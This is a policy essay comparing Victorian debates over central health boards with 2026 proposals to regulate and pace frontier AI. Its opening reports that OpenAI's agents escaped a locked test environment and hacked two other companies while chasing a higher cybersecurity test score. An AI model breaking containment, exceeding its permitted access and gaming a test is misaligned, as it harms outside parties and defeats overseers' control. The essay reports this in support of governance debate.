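On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI chose how to run the test, but companies that had no say in it bore part of the harm.

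A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them have signed. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

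The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count from 28 July, when signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. He noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Agreement among most of the other companies is not enough if one careless company can endanger everyone.

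The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to move faster than they think wise. It is weaker support for a central board, because the signatories asked for tools that governments might need later but did not say who should control them. Some signatories opposed any halt to development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording was far too mild.

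### Amodei's November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that by 2026 researchers could make good use of extra time.

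On 30 November he outlined a law to create that time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports in more detail:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a frontier model whenever it began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
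- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, internal use or training that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of employees would check safety practices inside each company.
- **A speed limit.** The law would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
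- **Pacing.** The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Parekh (2026), in his newsletter article *AI*, explains that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combination of thresholds and a power to stop training "close to a license to train".

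Amodei's reason for supporting compulsion resembles Chadwick's. Amodei has long argued that a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful in a "race to the top", because recruits and customers prefer careful companies and rivals copy what works. He still believes this but no longer thinks it is enough, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

Anthropic's conduct suggests how strong the competitive pressure is. Amodei, its CEO, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says that even a short wait helps and that Anthropic may lengthen it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,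 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused some training too. Companies can therefore slow down a little without a law, but Anthropic and OpenAI cannot make other companies do the same.

The plan is less centralized than Chadwick's. Private organizations could do the testing, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the rules could still face lawsuits. Amodei also wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

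### What would have to be true

Chadwick's case depends on facts that his own inquiry could not establish. Sewers and clean water had to save lives on roughly the scale he expected, and central pressure had to get them built sooner or better than towns would have managed alone. Self-interest also had to be the main cause of delay, because if a town held back over an untried design, an order from London could have forced it to build something that didn't work. And the central body had to last long enough to finish its work despite the resentment its orders caused.

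The case for compelling AI developers depends on having tests that can identify a dangerous model before it does harm. One signatory of the July letter, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it "will keep behaving well when it matters". Regulators also need enough expertise to challenge a company's account of its model, and authority over the developers most likely to be careless, some of whom may be in other countries.

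## The case against rule by a central board of experts

Few opponents of the General Board of Health wanted towns to stay filthy. Some denied that three men in London had the right to give a town orders. Others doubted that anyone yet knew how to drain a town properly, and some physicians thought the poor needed food and wages at least as much as sewers. Similar objections now come up in the argument over frontier AI.

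### Toulmin Smith on learning to govern

Joshua Toulmin Smith (1816–1869), a lawyer from Birmingham, made the constitutional objection most forcefully. He published *Local Self-Government and Centralization* in 1851, and in 1854 he helped to found the Anti-Centralisation Union, which lasted until 1857. In *Excerpts by Joshua Toulmin Smith*, a selection from his books, he defines local self-government as control of a matter by the greatest number of people, who know the most about it and have the most to gain if it goes well. He defines centralization as control by the smallest number, who know the least and have the least to gain.

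Nobody could prefer centralization as the book defines it. A reviewer for the weekly *The Leader* called the definitions arbitrary in April 1851. He admired much of the book but thought that centralization and self-government "must go hand in hand".

Toulmin Smith's best argument, which does not depend on the definitions, is that people who work something out for themselves gain independence and a habit of reflection, while people who follow orders learn only obedience, even if the immediate result is the same. Once people leave a matter to others, they stop watching it and comparing experiences. In time they cannot judge whether the work is any good, so central control would produce the local incompetence that seemed to justify it.

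He also complained that "irresponsible functionaries", meaning officials who did not answer to the public, could load ratepayers with permanent debts. A town would still be paying for its old works when somebody invented better ones.

His legal argument was weaker. He held that common law came from the people themselves, while statutes came from a body that only borrowed its authority from them, and he quoted the judge Edward Coke's opinion that common law could make an Act of Parliament void. By 1851 English courts had long accepted that Parliament was supreme, so no judge was likely to strike down the Public Health Act. The argument is stronger as a claim about legitimacy, because an Act could be valid even though the people it bound had never really agreed to it.

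Toulmin Smith favored active local government over laissez-faire. He thought free people had a duty to do whatever their community needed, and he wanted them to hold regular open meetings to examine their local representatives' work. Where local officials served private interests, he blamed the lack of such meetings. The local boards of the 1848 Act would probably not have satisfied him either, because a wealthy owner had six votes in electing them.

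The Spectator, which supported central government, argued in May 1848 that local government cannot exist without it, and joked that one opponent would object to "the centralized arrangement of the Solar system". The General Board was more accountable than Toulmin Smith implied, since a minister presided over it, the Crown could dismiss its other members, and many of its orders needed Parliament's approval.

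The stronger reply was that people were dying while towns learned, including children, who had no vote. During the Crimean War, Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* (now available at Dickens Journals Online) argued that preventable deaths caused more grief every year than a dozen wars could. It blamed "do-nothing bodies and obstructive boards".

Some towns were also slow to learn. Kingston upon Thames got a reformed council in 1835, but in 1893 the council was still refusing to provide an isolation hospital, despite criticism from the medical officer, the local poor-law guardians and the county council. *Reluctant Reformers* (Reading, 2008) quotes an official of the central Local Government Board who wrote that Kingston was "systematically ignoring the Board" and suggested holding up its loans for electric lighting until it provided necessities. But it also warns against taking central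 officials' opinions of towns at face value. The commissioners who condemned Kingston in 1835 were mostly young liberal barristers, and the government expected them to find evidence for a reform it had already decided on.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Toulmin Smith feared that central boards would turn the projects of "interested individuals" into law. The closest charge in AI policy is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should control. Axios reported in December 2026 that Trump's adviser David Sacks had applied the phrase to Amodei's November plan.

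Central regulation might favor the leading AI companies. Anthropic can spread the cost of risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators over a very large revenue, but a new competitor cannot. The leading companies also employ many of the few people who understand frontier models well, so a regulator would probably have to recruit from those companies or depend on their advice.

Supporters of central regulation can reply that a company may benefit from a rule that the public also needs. It therefore matters which companies a rule would restrain. Amodei's proposed limit on the pace of progress would restrain the leading companies first, including Anthropic, and could let slower competitors catch up. The computing-power threshold in his testing rules would exempt most small developers, though the costs could still deter a company just above it.

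Voluntary rules do not remove the danger either. Under the White House Accord, which Sacks welcomed, companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### What Leamington spent on its sewage

The practical objection is that a council might delay because the problem was hard. *Muddling in bumbledom* (Hamlin, 1988) examines sewage treatment in Merthyr Tydfil and Leamington and water supply in Cheltenham and Wakefield between 1855 and 1885. "Bumbledom" was a mocking name for self-important local officials. The towns' councils had to choose between untested technologies while experts contradicted one another and neighbours threatened to sue.

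Leamington, a spa town in Warwickshire, did much of what the sanitary reformers wanted. An 1850 report to the General Board found slums there. Leamington History Group's *Nineteenth Century Slums in Leamington Spa* explains that they were worse than those in nearby towns because they had been built recently. The town then built a thorough system of drains, with water closets in nearly every house, but this left it with a large amount of sewage and nowhere to put it.

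People living along the Leam and Avon refused to let Leamington discharge its sewage into the rivers. The local board of health consulted Thomas Wicksteed, an engineer who specialized in sewage treatment, and he recommended a site in what is now Victoria Park. According to Leamington History Group's *Princes Drive Treatment Works*, the scheme went no further.

The board turned to the lime process, in which lime makes the solid matter settle in tanks so that the liquid can flow into the river. An 1874 newspaper account, Papers Past's *Lord Warwick's Sewage Farm*, gives the running cost as £350 to £500 a year. The treated liquid was still so foul that the river's users went to the Court of Chancery, which ordered the board to stop discharging sewage or treated liquid. The board spent more than £5,000 on the litigation, enough to run the lime works for at least ten years.

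The next method was the ABC process, named after alum, blood and clay. Sillar, a promoter of the process, reported trials at Leicester, Tottenham and Leamington in his pamphlet *The A.B.C. sewage process* (about 1868). The Native Guano Company, which hoped to make manure from sewage, ran Leamington's works for a time, but this did not solve the problem either.

Finally, the Earl of Warwick offered £450 a year for thirty years for all the town's sewage, provided the board pumped it to the highest point of his estate at Heathcote, a mile and a half away. The chairman of the board laid the cornerstone for the new works' chimney on 11 May 1871. The works cost £16,239, and nearly a third of that went on the pipe to the estate.

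Pumping cost about £1,000 a year, or £550 after the Earl's payment. If the board borrowed the £16,239 at 5 per cent over thirty years, repayments would have added about £1,060 a year, bringing the total to roughly £1,600, more than three times the highest cost of the lime process. Chadwick had expected farmers to want town sewage, and Leamington did find a landowner willing to pay for it, but his money covered less than half the cost of pumping.

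The arrangement worked, at least for a while. By 1874 the Earl's 375-acre farm was growing wheat, vegetables and rye grass on the sewage of 25,000 people, and the town faced no more lawsuits. But the newspaper's correspondent was an enthusiast, and only the Earl's office knew whether the farm made a profit.

Leamington's board was partly to blame for its troubles. Chancery had set it specific tasks, and when the board was slow to carry them out, the court issued orders to seize its property. But an order from London to build drains sooner would only have brought the same dispute forward. Rosenthal, in *The River Pollution Dilemma in Victorian England*, follows ten such disputes, in places as different as Birmingham and Tunbridge Wells, in which courts had to weigh landowners' right to clean rivers against towns' need for drainage. King's Collections' *Urban sewage disposal* notes that river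 pollution increased resistance to sewers.

Hardy's *Edwin Chadwick Revisited*, a review of Hamlin's 1998 book on Chadwick, describes disagreements among engineers over whether sewers should be large or small. Towns therefore could not rely on engineers to settle the question. Engineers such as Thomas Hawksley adapted their designs to what a town wanted and could afford, whereas Chadwick thought an engineer should find the right principle and stick to it. He told some local authorities that their years of improvements had wasted ratepayers' money and endangered lives. Central experts also made technical errors, so towns had reason to be cautious.

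Better engineering could not have removed every conflict, because a sewage works has to be built somewhere and people nearby may object. Hamlin (2017) describes the appeal of technocracy, or rule by technical experts, as "a pretense that conflict can be denied".

Supporters of a central authority can answer that many disputes crossed town boundaries, so towns could not settle them alone. On the lower Thames, towns from Barnes to Hampton formed a joint sewerage board in 1877. Wellcome Library's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Surbiton* (1908) says the board considered many plans over eight years but did nothing practical before Parliament dissolved it. A central body could have chosen one of the plans. It could also have paid for trials of lime, ABC and irrigation and shared the results with every town, which would have been cheaper than letting each town find out for itself.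 But this supports central research and a means of settling disputes more than making every town build the same system.

### State experiments with AI rules

Defenders of state AI laws argue that states can find out what works before Congress chooses a rule for everyone. Toulmin Smith made a similar argument about towns in 1849, predicting a "healthy spirit of emulation" between neighbours as better communications spread each new discovery.

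If California's 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents proves too long, or New York's 72-hour deadline produces reports too hasty to be useful, other states can learn from it. National regulators acting first would have had to choose a deadline without that experience.

The usual reply is that a local experiment should put mainly local people at risk. Leamington's failed treatment harmed people along two rivers, but a dangerous model released under one state's weak rules could harm people anywhere. The experiments may also be hard to interpret, because the same few companies operate under both the California and New York laws and might follow the stricter rule everywhere, leaving nothing to compare.

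These replies are strongest for decisions about whether to release a dangerous model. They are weaker for reporting deadlines or employee protections, because a state can try such rules without much added danger to the rest of the country.

### What Chadwick's focus on filth left out

A third group of critics thought Chadwick had defined the problem too narrowly. The Edinburgh physician William Alison argued that destitution helped fever to spread, though he did not claim it was the only cause. In a passage quoted in a contemporary review, *First Report of the Commissioners for Inquiring into the State of Large Towns*, he wrote that destitution "prepares victims for fever, but the fever 'bides its time'". On this view, an epidemic would spread much further where poor people had too little help.

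The two theories led to different remedies. Another medical review of the time, *An Inquiry into the Sources and Mode of Action of the Poison of Fever*, contrasted physicians who would build sewers and whitewash houses with those who would also provide clothing and fuel and relieve the threat of starvation. A third, *On the Management of the Poor in Scotland*, complained that witnesses to official inquiries looked "too exclusively" at local nuisances and neglected food, clothing and employment.

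Chadwick had a professional reason to prefer sewers. If Alison was right, the Poor Law Commission's cuts to relief were probably making epidemics worse. In 1839 Chadwick argued with the statistician William Farr, who thought hunger contributed to many deaths. Chadwick wanted Farr to concentrate on the diseases people finally died of. The death of a labourer weakened by hunger and killed by typhus would then be recorded only as a typhus death, with no mention of hunger.

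Hamlin's *Public Health and Social Justice in the Age of Chadwick* (1998) describes how public health came to mean water and sewers. Hamlin calls the change a "retreat of public medicine" from the great social issues of the Industrial Revolution. In Hardy's summary of Hamlin's argument, Chadwick used sanitation to draw attention away from poverty as a cause of disease and from the failures of the new poor law. Chadwick's inquiry also concentrated on working men and gave little attention to the particular problems of women, children and old people.

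Hanley (2000), in *Review of Public Health and Social Justice in the Age of Chadwick*, agrees with Hamlin that Chadwick's programme was not an objective response to worsening conditions. But he thinks Hamlin "protests too much" in treating it as politically harmless, since it made property owners pay for sewers.

Chadwick's motives also don't show whether he chose the wrong remedy. A well-fed family could still catch cholera from contaminated water, and a sewer protected tenants whether or not their wages rose. Hamlin shows that officials had reasons to ignore poverty, but showing that they chose badly would also require evidence that spending the same money on food or relief would have saved more lives.

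Defenders of the sanitary approach have two further replies. Gorsky, a historian of public health, objects to accounts that treat the approach only as a form of "rule", because they overlook the redistribution that paid for it and its contribution to the fall in deaths. The profession also widened its interests later. *Infant mortality and social causality* finds that local public health professionals became the most prominent voices on urban poverty and health in the Edwardian period, but that was about sixty years after Chadwick's report, too late for poor families in the 1840s.

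### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Some critics of AI safety policy similarly complain that attention to possible catastrophes leaves too little for harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The same year, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that AI safety depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on its technical design.

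Several recent proposals do leave these harms out. If a hiring model unfairly rejected 100,000 applicants, that would not be one of the dangers for which Amodei wants the government to block models. It would probably also fall outside the House draft's definition of a catastrophic risk, because the model would not have injured anyone or damaged any property.

The public appears to worry about both kinds of risk. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters about 18 possible harms. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage. The voters rated AI's risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and were more likely to want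 development to slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that governments should balance their efforts across all types of risk.

Only 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 researchers invited to take part in the survey agreed, so the participants may not be typical. The survey also came before the more capable models of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. And it measured what people worried about, not whether work on one danger took money or attention from another.

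Supporters of a central regulator for catastrophic risks can reply that some catastrophes would be impossible to undo, while courts and other agencies can already deal with many everyday harms. A regulator with a narrow task may also do it better. Amodei's plan would also allow lawsuits and, in most areas, stricter state laws.

That reply fails if a law regulates only catastrophic risks but overrides every state AI law, because people would then have fewer protections against present harms, however much attention those harms received. The House draft would spare state laws on the use of AI, but the reported Senate draft might not, so its exact wording matters a good deal to these critics.

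### Why the critics want different remedies

Toulmin Smith and Alison both disagreed with Chadwick, but their proposals would have been hard to combine in one law. Alison argued for adequate relief wherever people were destitute, which would have required more public spending. Toulmin Smith rejected a national poor rate because he thought it would keep residents from seeing how much their own area was paying. He wanted local people to organize useful paid work for the unemployed instead.

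The critics of central AI regulation disagree with one another in similar ways. Sacks objects to the federal powers Amodei proposes, but the administration he advises also wants to override state laws. Brad Carson, who opposed the House preemption bill, wants national rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Critics concerned with present harms often want more regulation, including rules for products that would never count as frontier models. Dropping the plan for a strong federal regulator would satisfy Sacks, but the others would still want laws that he might oppose.

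## The case for central standards carried out by local bodies

Toulmin Smith feared that people who took orders from London would forget how to govern themselves. The philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) took that danger seriously, but doubted that a town left entirely alone would learn much either. He proposed that national government set principles and gather knowledge, and that local bodies do the work. England's sanitary system developed roughly along these lines after the General Board of Health closed in 1858.

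### Mill on power and knowledge

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill sorted local business by whose interests it affected. Paving, lighting and, in ordinary circumstances, house drains mattered to hardly anyone outside the town, so the town should manage them. Police and prisons mattered to the whole country and needed the same rules everywhere, so central government should set the rules and send inspectors to check that local officers followed them. Sanitary regulation and poor relief were harder to place because the whole country had an interest in them, but Mill thought only local bodies could manage them.

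Mill thought local councillors usually knew less than ministers and civil servants, and answered to a smaller and less informed public. But they cared more about the result, and their neighbours could watch them. Officials sent from London would need watching too, and only local people could see what they did in the town. Central government's great advantage was that it could learn from every town at once, and from other countries. He concluded: "Power may be localised, but knowledge, to be most useful, must be centralised."

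The central authority Mill described would pass one town's experience on to others, offer advice, make councils keep and publish records, and enforce whatever general laws Parliament had passed. Mill would let a town mismanage its own interests but not harm other people's. In extreme cases the government could dissolve a council, but not appoint a new one.

He also replied to Toulmin Smith's argument that people learn by governing themselves: "It is but a poor education that associates ignorance with ignorance." He compared a government that does everything to a schoolmaster who does his pupils' exercises for them, and one that neither acts nor advises to a school where untaught pupils have to teach each other.

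This argument assumes that the central authority knows more than local bodies. Chadwick's quarrels with engineers show that a central official could be just as sure of himself without the evidence. Mill's scheme offers some protection against this, because an authority that collects results from many towns might find out that its advice was bad.

### What replaced the General Board

In 1858 Parliament divided the Board's work between the Home Office and the Privy Council, neither of which could make a town build a sewer. The Home Office took over the Local Government Act Office, which held inquiries through its engineers and handled towns' requests to borrow. The Privy Council took on a small medical department under John Simon.

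Simon's department spent its early years collecting evidence. One of its investigators examined 5,375 labourers' houses across the forty counties of England. At Simon's request, the Registrar-General calculated death rates by age and cause for every registration district, so that anyone could compare an unhealthy district with a healthy one. The figures went to Parliament in 1864, while Simon was preparing to ask for stronger laws.

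The Sanitary Act 1866 followed, partly by luck. The government that introduced the bill fell in June, and the bill might have been lost with it, but cholera had broken out again in London and the new ministry took the bill up. The Act required local authorities to inspect their districts and deal with nuisances, the legal term for filth and other conditions dangerous to health. Simon wrote that sanitary law had acquired "the novel virtue of an imperative mood". The Act also let every district supply water and treated overcrowded houses as nuisances.

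It was often unclear which local authority had to obey the law. Parliament had given sewers to one kind of authority and nuisances to another, and by 1868 a rural parish could have one body in charge of its privies and another in charge of its pigsties. A Royal Sanitary Commission sat from 1869 to 1871 and heard nearly a hundred witnesses. It recommended a single health authority in every place and a single minister over them all. The commissioners wanted to "leave direction only in the Central power", so the minister's department would keep local authorities at work without doing the work for them.

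Parliament carried out most of this plan in three steps. An Act of 1871 created the Local Government Board. The Public Health Act 1872 gave every district a sanitary authority, which had to appoint a medical officer. The Public Health Act 1875 then gathered the law into one statute and repealed all or part of 22 earlier ones.

### Inspection

Until 1869 the medical department's only permanent inspectors worked on vaccination. That year it appointed two for general sanitary work, and more followed. Better information soon helped the department decide where to send them. Before 1870, it could take nearly two years for anyone in London to learn what people in a provincial district had died of. The Registrar-General then began publishing deaths from the main infectious diseases, for every sub-district, a month after each quarter ended. If typhoid killed a dozen people in a small town between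 January and March, Simon could learn of it by the end of April and send an inspector.

The inspectors mostly gave advice. When cholera spread towards the Baltic in 1871, they visited 48 ports to check that each could isolate the sick and disinfect their belongings, and suggested improvements. The local authorities then ran their own defences, and there was no national quarantine. Simon expected to find some deliberate neglect, but far more ignorance, both of the law and of what caused disease. He thought many authorities would be glad of help.

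Simon also saw that a central office could ask for too much. The Royal Commission wanted every medical officer to send London detailed returns on houses, drains, factories and food. Simon thought this would leave the office with "haystacks to be searched for needles", and that a visit would usually reveal more than a form. He believed central interference should shrink as local bodies learned their work.

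The Local Government Board disappointed Simon for a different reason. Officials from the old Poor Law Board filled its senior posts and could decide when to consult its doctors and engineers. Simon lost influence under this arrangement and retired in 1876, so he was not a neutral judge. But he had noticed a real gap in Mill's scheme, which is that a ministry can employ the people with the most knowledge and still make its decisions without them.

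### Loans, salaries and model byelaws

Local authorities still needed central consent to borrow, as they had under the General Board. This let the central government influence the design of expensive works without ordering any town to build them. The 1875 Act made borrowing easier by extending the maximum repayment period from thirty years to sixty and raising the limit on a district's debt from one year's assessable value to two. At 5 per cent, a loan of £1,000 cost about £65 a year over thirty years and £53 a year over sixty. New loans had already more than quadrupled between 1858 and 1870–71, under the old terms.

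The power to refuse loans gave officials leverage only over towns that wanted to borrow. They could sometimes get around this limit by delaying a loan for something the council did want, as one official suggested doing with Kingston's electric lighting.

Grants gave reluctant councils a reason to cooperate. After the 1872 Act, central government offered to repay half of a medical officer's salary if the Local Government Board approved his qualifications, pay and terms. A council could refuse the money and keep more control over the post. For example, an officer with a salary of £100 would cost ratepayers £50 with the grant, but a council that wanted a cheap and obedient doctor could still hire one for £50 without the grant.

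Simon had warned that Parliament should settle what a medical officer would do and how he would keep his independence, and consider whether enough qualified people existed, before requiring every district to have one. Otherwise some councils would obey in name only. He would have preferred to start with the larger towns.

Model byelaws were cheaper still, because a council could adopt rules drafted by the Local Government Board, on such matters as the width of new streets and the drains of new houses, instead of paying a lawyer to write its own. A council's byelaws needed the Board's approval, so using the model also avoided arguments. But councils could ignore a model. The Board circulated one on decent lodgings for hop-pickers, based on recommendations drawn up by the clergyman John Young Stratton's society. Stratton later told a royal commission that the model had failed because nobody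 had to adopt it.

### Default power and the drains of Brentwood

Section 49 of the Sanitary Act 1866 let the Home Secretary investigate complaints that a local authority had failed to provide sewers or water, or to remove nuisances. He could then set a deadline and, if the authority missed it, appoint someone to do the work and charge the authority for it. This went further than Mill, who would have let the government dismiss a council but not appoint its replacement.

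The government used the power rarely. Gutchen (1961), in *Local Improvements And Centralization In Nineteenth-Century England*, lists only seven places where it had done so by about 1871, none of them a large town: Wetheringsett and Sudbury in Suffolk, Brentwood and Epping in Essex, Southover in Sussex, Hillmorton in Warwickshire and Barnard Castle in County Durham. The threat may have been enough elsewhere, or the Home Office may have been reluctant to confront a powerful council. We cannot tell which from the number of cases alone.

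Brentwood's case outlasted the General Board. The town had grown quickly and drained mainly into cesspools. After residents complained, the General Board ordered an inquiry in 1857 and sent Alfred Dickens, an engineer. His report, as summarized by British History Online, found unpaved streets, a poor water supply and bad drains. He recommended a local board of health. The government ordered one in 1858 but cancelled the order the same year, probably because the General Board was closing.

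The town had split into a "clean" party and a "dirty" party. Dickens thought the clean party more respectable and more intelligent. He reported that a leader of the dirty party, a Mr Tower, owned cottages that needed a good deal of work. That fits Chadwick's theory that landlords blocked reform to save money, though Dickens was an inspector whose advice Tower had opposed.

The campaign for drains revived in 1865. Early in 1867 the Billericay poor-law union, the group of parishes that ran poor relief in the area, sent the Home Office a critical report on Brentwood. The parish vestry replied that there was no serious danger to health and that cesspools were adequate. It also accused the union of creating large nuisances while trying to cure small ones. Both bodies then appointed sewerage committees, but neither seems to have achieved much.

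The Home Office sent another inspector, Arnold Taylor, in 1867, and he reported again in 1870. By then he thought most ratepayers, particularly the smaller ones, were "opposed to all proper sanitary improvements". The government used its power under section 49 and had built the main drains by 1871, fourteen years after the first inquiry and five years after Parliament created that power.

W. R. Preston, a local solicitor and land developer, agreed to spread the sewage on land beside his house in Upminster. British History Online records that the smell travelled for miles. In 1881 Preston fled, bankrupt, and the landowner told the sanitary authority to remove its sewers. The authority took legal action, bought part of the site and finished new works there in 1884, but the system was still incomplete and defective in 1895.

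Default power gave Brentwood drains that its vestry would not have built, but it did not create a local body that wanted to look after them. A local committee ran the drainage district from 1878, under constant attack from a surgeon and property developer who was said to oppose extending the drains. Others in the town disagreed with him, and in 1882 ratepayers asked for a local board, which the General Board had tried to give them 24 years earlier. They did not get one.

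Under the 1875 Act, the Local Government Board could still appoint someone to do the work when a local authority defaulted, but it could now also ask a court to order the authority to do it. A court order left the authority in charge of its own sewers, which was closer to Mill's idea, but it depended on unwilling people to carry it out.

### Laws that began in a single town

Mill expected central government to learn from the localities as well as teach them. The historian Simon Szreter argues in *A central role for local government?* (2001) that this largely happened. He writes that when Victorian governments legislated, they were almost always extending to the whole country something that one town had already tried, such as public housing in Glasgow, free school meals in Birmingham and the notification of infectious diseases in Bolton.

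Notification meant that a doctor who found a case of a disease such as scarlet fever had to report it to the town's health authorities, who could then isolate the patient. Bolton obtained the power to require these reports through a local Act in 1877. Parliament let other towns adopt the system in 1889 and made it compulsory everywhere in 1899. By then doctors and officials had two decades of evidence about whether the reports were useful and whether patients would avoid doctors who made them.

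Local bodies also appointed medical officers of health before national law required them to. Liverpool appointed the first in 1847, the City of London appointed Simon in 1848, and the national requirement came in 1872.

Learning this way was expensive. Local authorities promoted 335 local bills between 1858 and 1872, more than half of them from northern towns, and each meant paying lawyers and fighting opponents in Parliament. Poor towns could seldom afford to experiment, so they had to wait for results from other towns.

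Szreter wrote his paper to persuade Tony Blair's government to give power back to councils, and his "almost always" may be too strong. The duties in the 1866 Act owed much to Simon's national surveys, and no town could have tested the central government's power to step in when a local authority failed to act. Still, Szreter's examples show that central standards can be better when localities remain free to go beyond them.

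### Birmingham and its voters

Birmingham was the most famous case of local leaders persuading their own town to spend more on improvements. In the 1860s, nonconformist ministers there began to preach what became known as the civic gospel, the belief that wealthy people had a duty to improve their city and that private charity was not enough. Joseph Chamberlain, who ran a large screw-making company, took up the cause, and by 1875 he had won three consecutive elections as mayor. He told businessmen that their low rates were a "false economy", because money spent on homes, streets and schools would make their workers more productive.

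He also found ways to spend without raising the rates immediately. With Parliament's permission, big cities took out long-term loans secured on their future rates. They used some of the money to buy or build gas, water and tram services, and spent the profits on other services or on keeping rates down. Other cities copied Birmingham and Glasgow. According to Szreter, total government spending doubled from 3 to 6 per cent of national product between about 1870 and 1905, while local government's share of that spending grew from 32 to 51 per cent. Local spending therefore rose from about 1 to about 3 per cent of national product.

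The central government did not order any of this, so people who would leave sanitation to localities can also cite Birmingham as evidence. But Birmingham had rich manufacturers who wanted a public role, and a system that relied on civic pride would have served it much better than Mr Tower's Brentwood.

Szreter gives part of the credit to the expansion of the vote. Until the late 1860s, shopkeepers and other small owners, who wanted low rates, dominated local elections. Reforms between 1867 and 1884 enfranchised many working men who rented their homes and received no rate bill, but whose families would benefit from clean water.

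Chapman's *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (2024) tests the link between the right to vote and town spending, using yearly accounts from 150 towns between 1867 and 1900. It compares changes within each town as more men gained the vote, allowing for trends that affected all towns and for differences in population and crowding. Spending on water, sewers, streets and other public goods rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, peaked where about half of adult men could vote, and then fell. The largest fall was about a quarter of a typical town's spending per person.

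Chapman argues that very poor families needed the money for food. A sewer might have been worth more to them in the long run, but a higher rate, passed on in the rent, could leave them with less to eat that week. He also looks at national reforms between 1869 and 1878 that made it easier for poor tenants to vote. Taxes and spending grew more slowly in towns where these reforms increased the proportion of poor voters than in other towns.

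This is a problem for Szreter's argument, because half of adult men in a typical town could already vote before 1869, so in many places the later reforms would have held spending back. Spending still rose nationally, but Chapman's method excludes the rise shared by all towns, so it can't show what caused it. Cheap loans, richer ratepayers and the example of Birmingham may all have mattered more than the vote. An earlier study by Aidt, Daunton and Dutta used similar data but reached different results. Chapman attributes the difference to his larger set of towns.

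Supporters of central standards can cite Chapman's finding, and Taylor's report that Brentwood's smaller ratepayers opposed the drains, as reasons not to rely on local democracy alone. But if poor voters resisted sewers because they could not afford them, a grant from national taxes would have met their objection better than an order to build them.

### The cost of waiting

The obvious complaint about this approach is that it was slow. Parliament took 18 years after the first Public Health Act to create a default power and 24 to give every district a health authority. Meanwhile, people went on dying of diseases that reformers already knew how to reduce. Brentwood's drains of 1871, for example, came too late for a child who died there in 1865. Simon's own surveys in the 1860s found filth "under the eyes and noses of authorities appointed to remove them".

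Defenders of the system can answer that no faster approach was available. The General Board had tried to push towns harder and had lost its leaders within six years. Many towns still had no safe way to dispose of sewage, and the country was short of trained health officers. Simon also believed that patience had helped politically. He wrote that by 1871 general goodwill had replaced the hostility his department faced at the start.

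That answer excuses only some of the delay. Officials knew what was wrong in Brentwood in 1858, and the remedy Parliament eventually chose was fairly simple. In 1848, Parliament could have given local boards clear duties and given the government power to step in when they failed, while still leaving towns to build and run their own works. The delay came partly from Parliament's reluctance to compel anybody, but a law that divides the work between central and local government can include powers of compulsion from the start.

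### A national floor for AI rules

The closest equivalent in AI policy is a national floor, like the one Brad Carson wants, that states could exceed. For example, Congress might adopt California's deadline for reporting safety incidents while New York kept its shorter one. A federal office would collect the reports from every state and publish the findings, much as officials in London learned from the Registrar-General's returns where people were dying. States would enforce the rules, and the federal government would step in if they did not.

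Governor Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish information about their safety practices and outsiders would check it. The law would protect employees who reported dangers and independent researchers who tested models. A reporting system would collect cases of harm after release, so that regulators could see where existing laws fell short.

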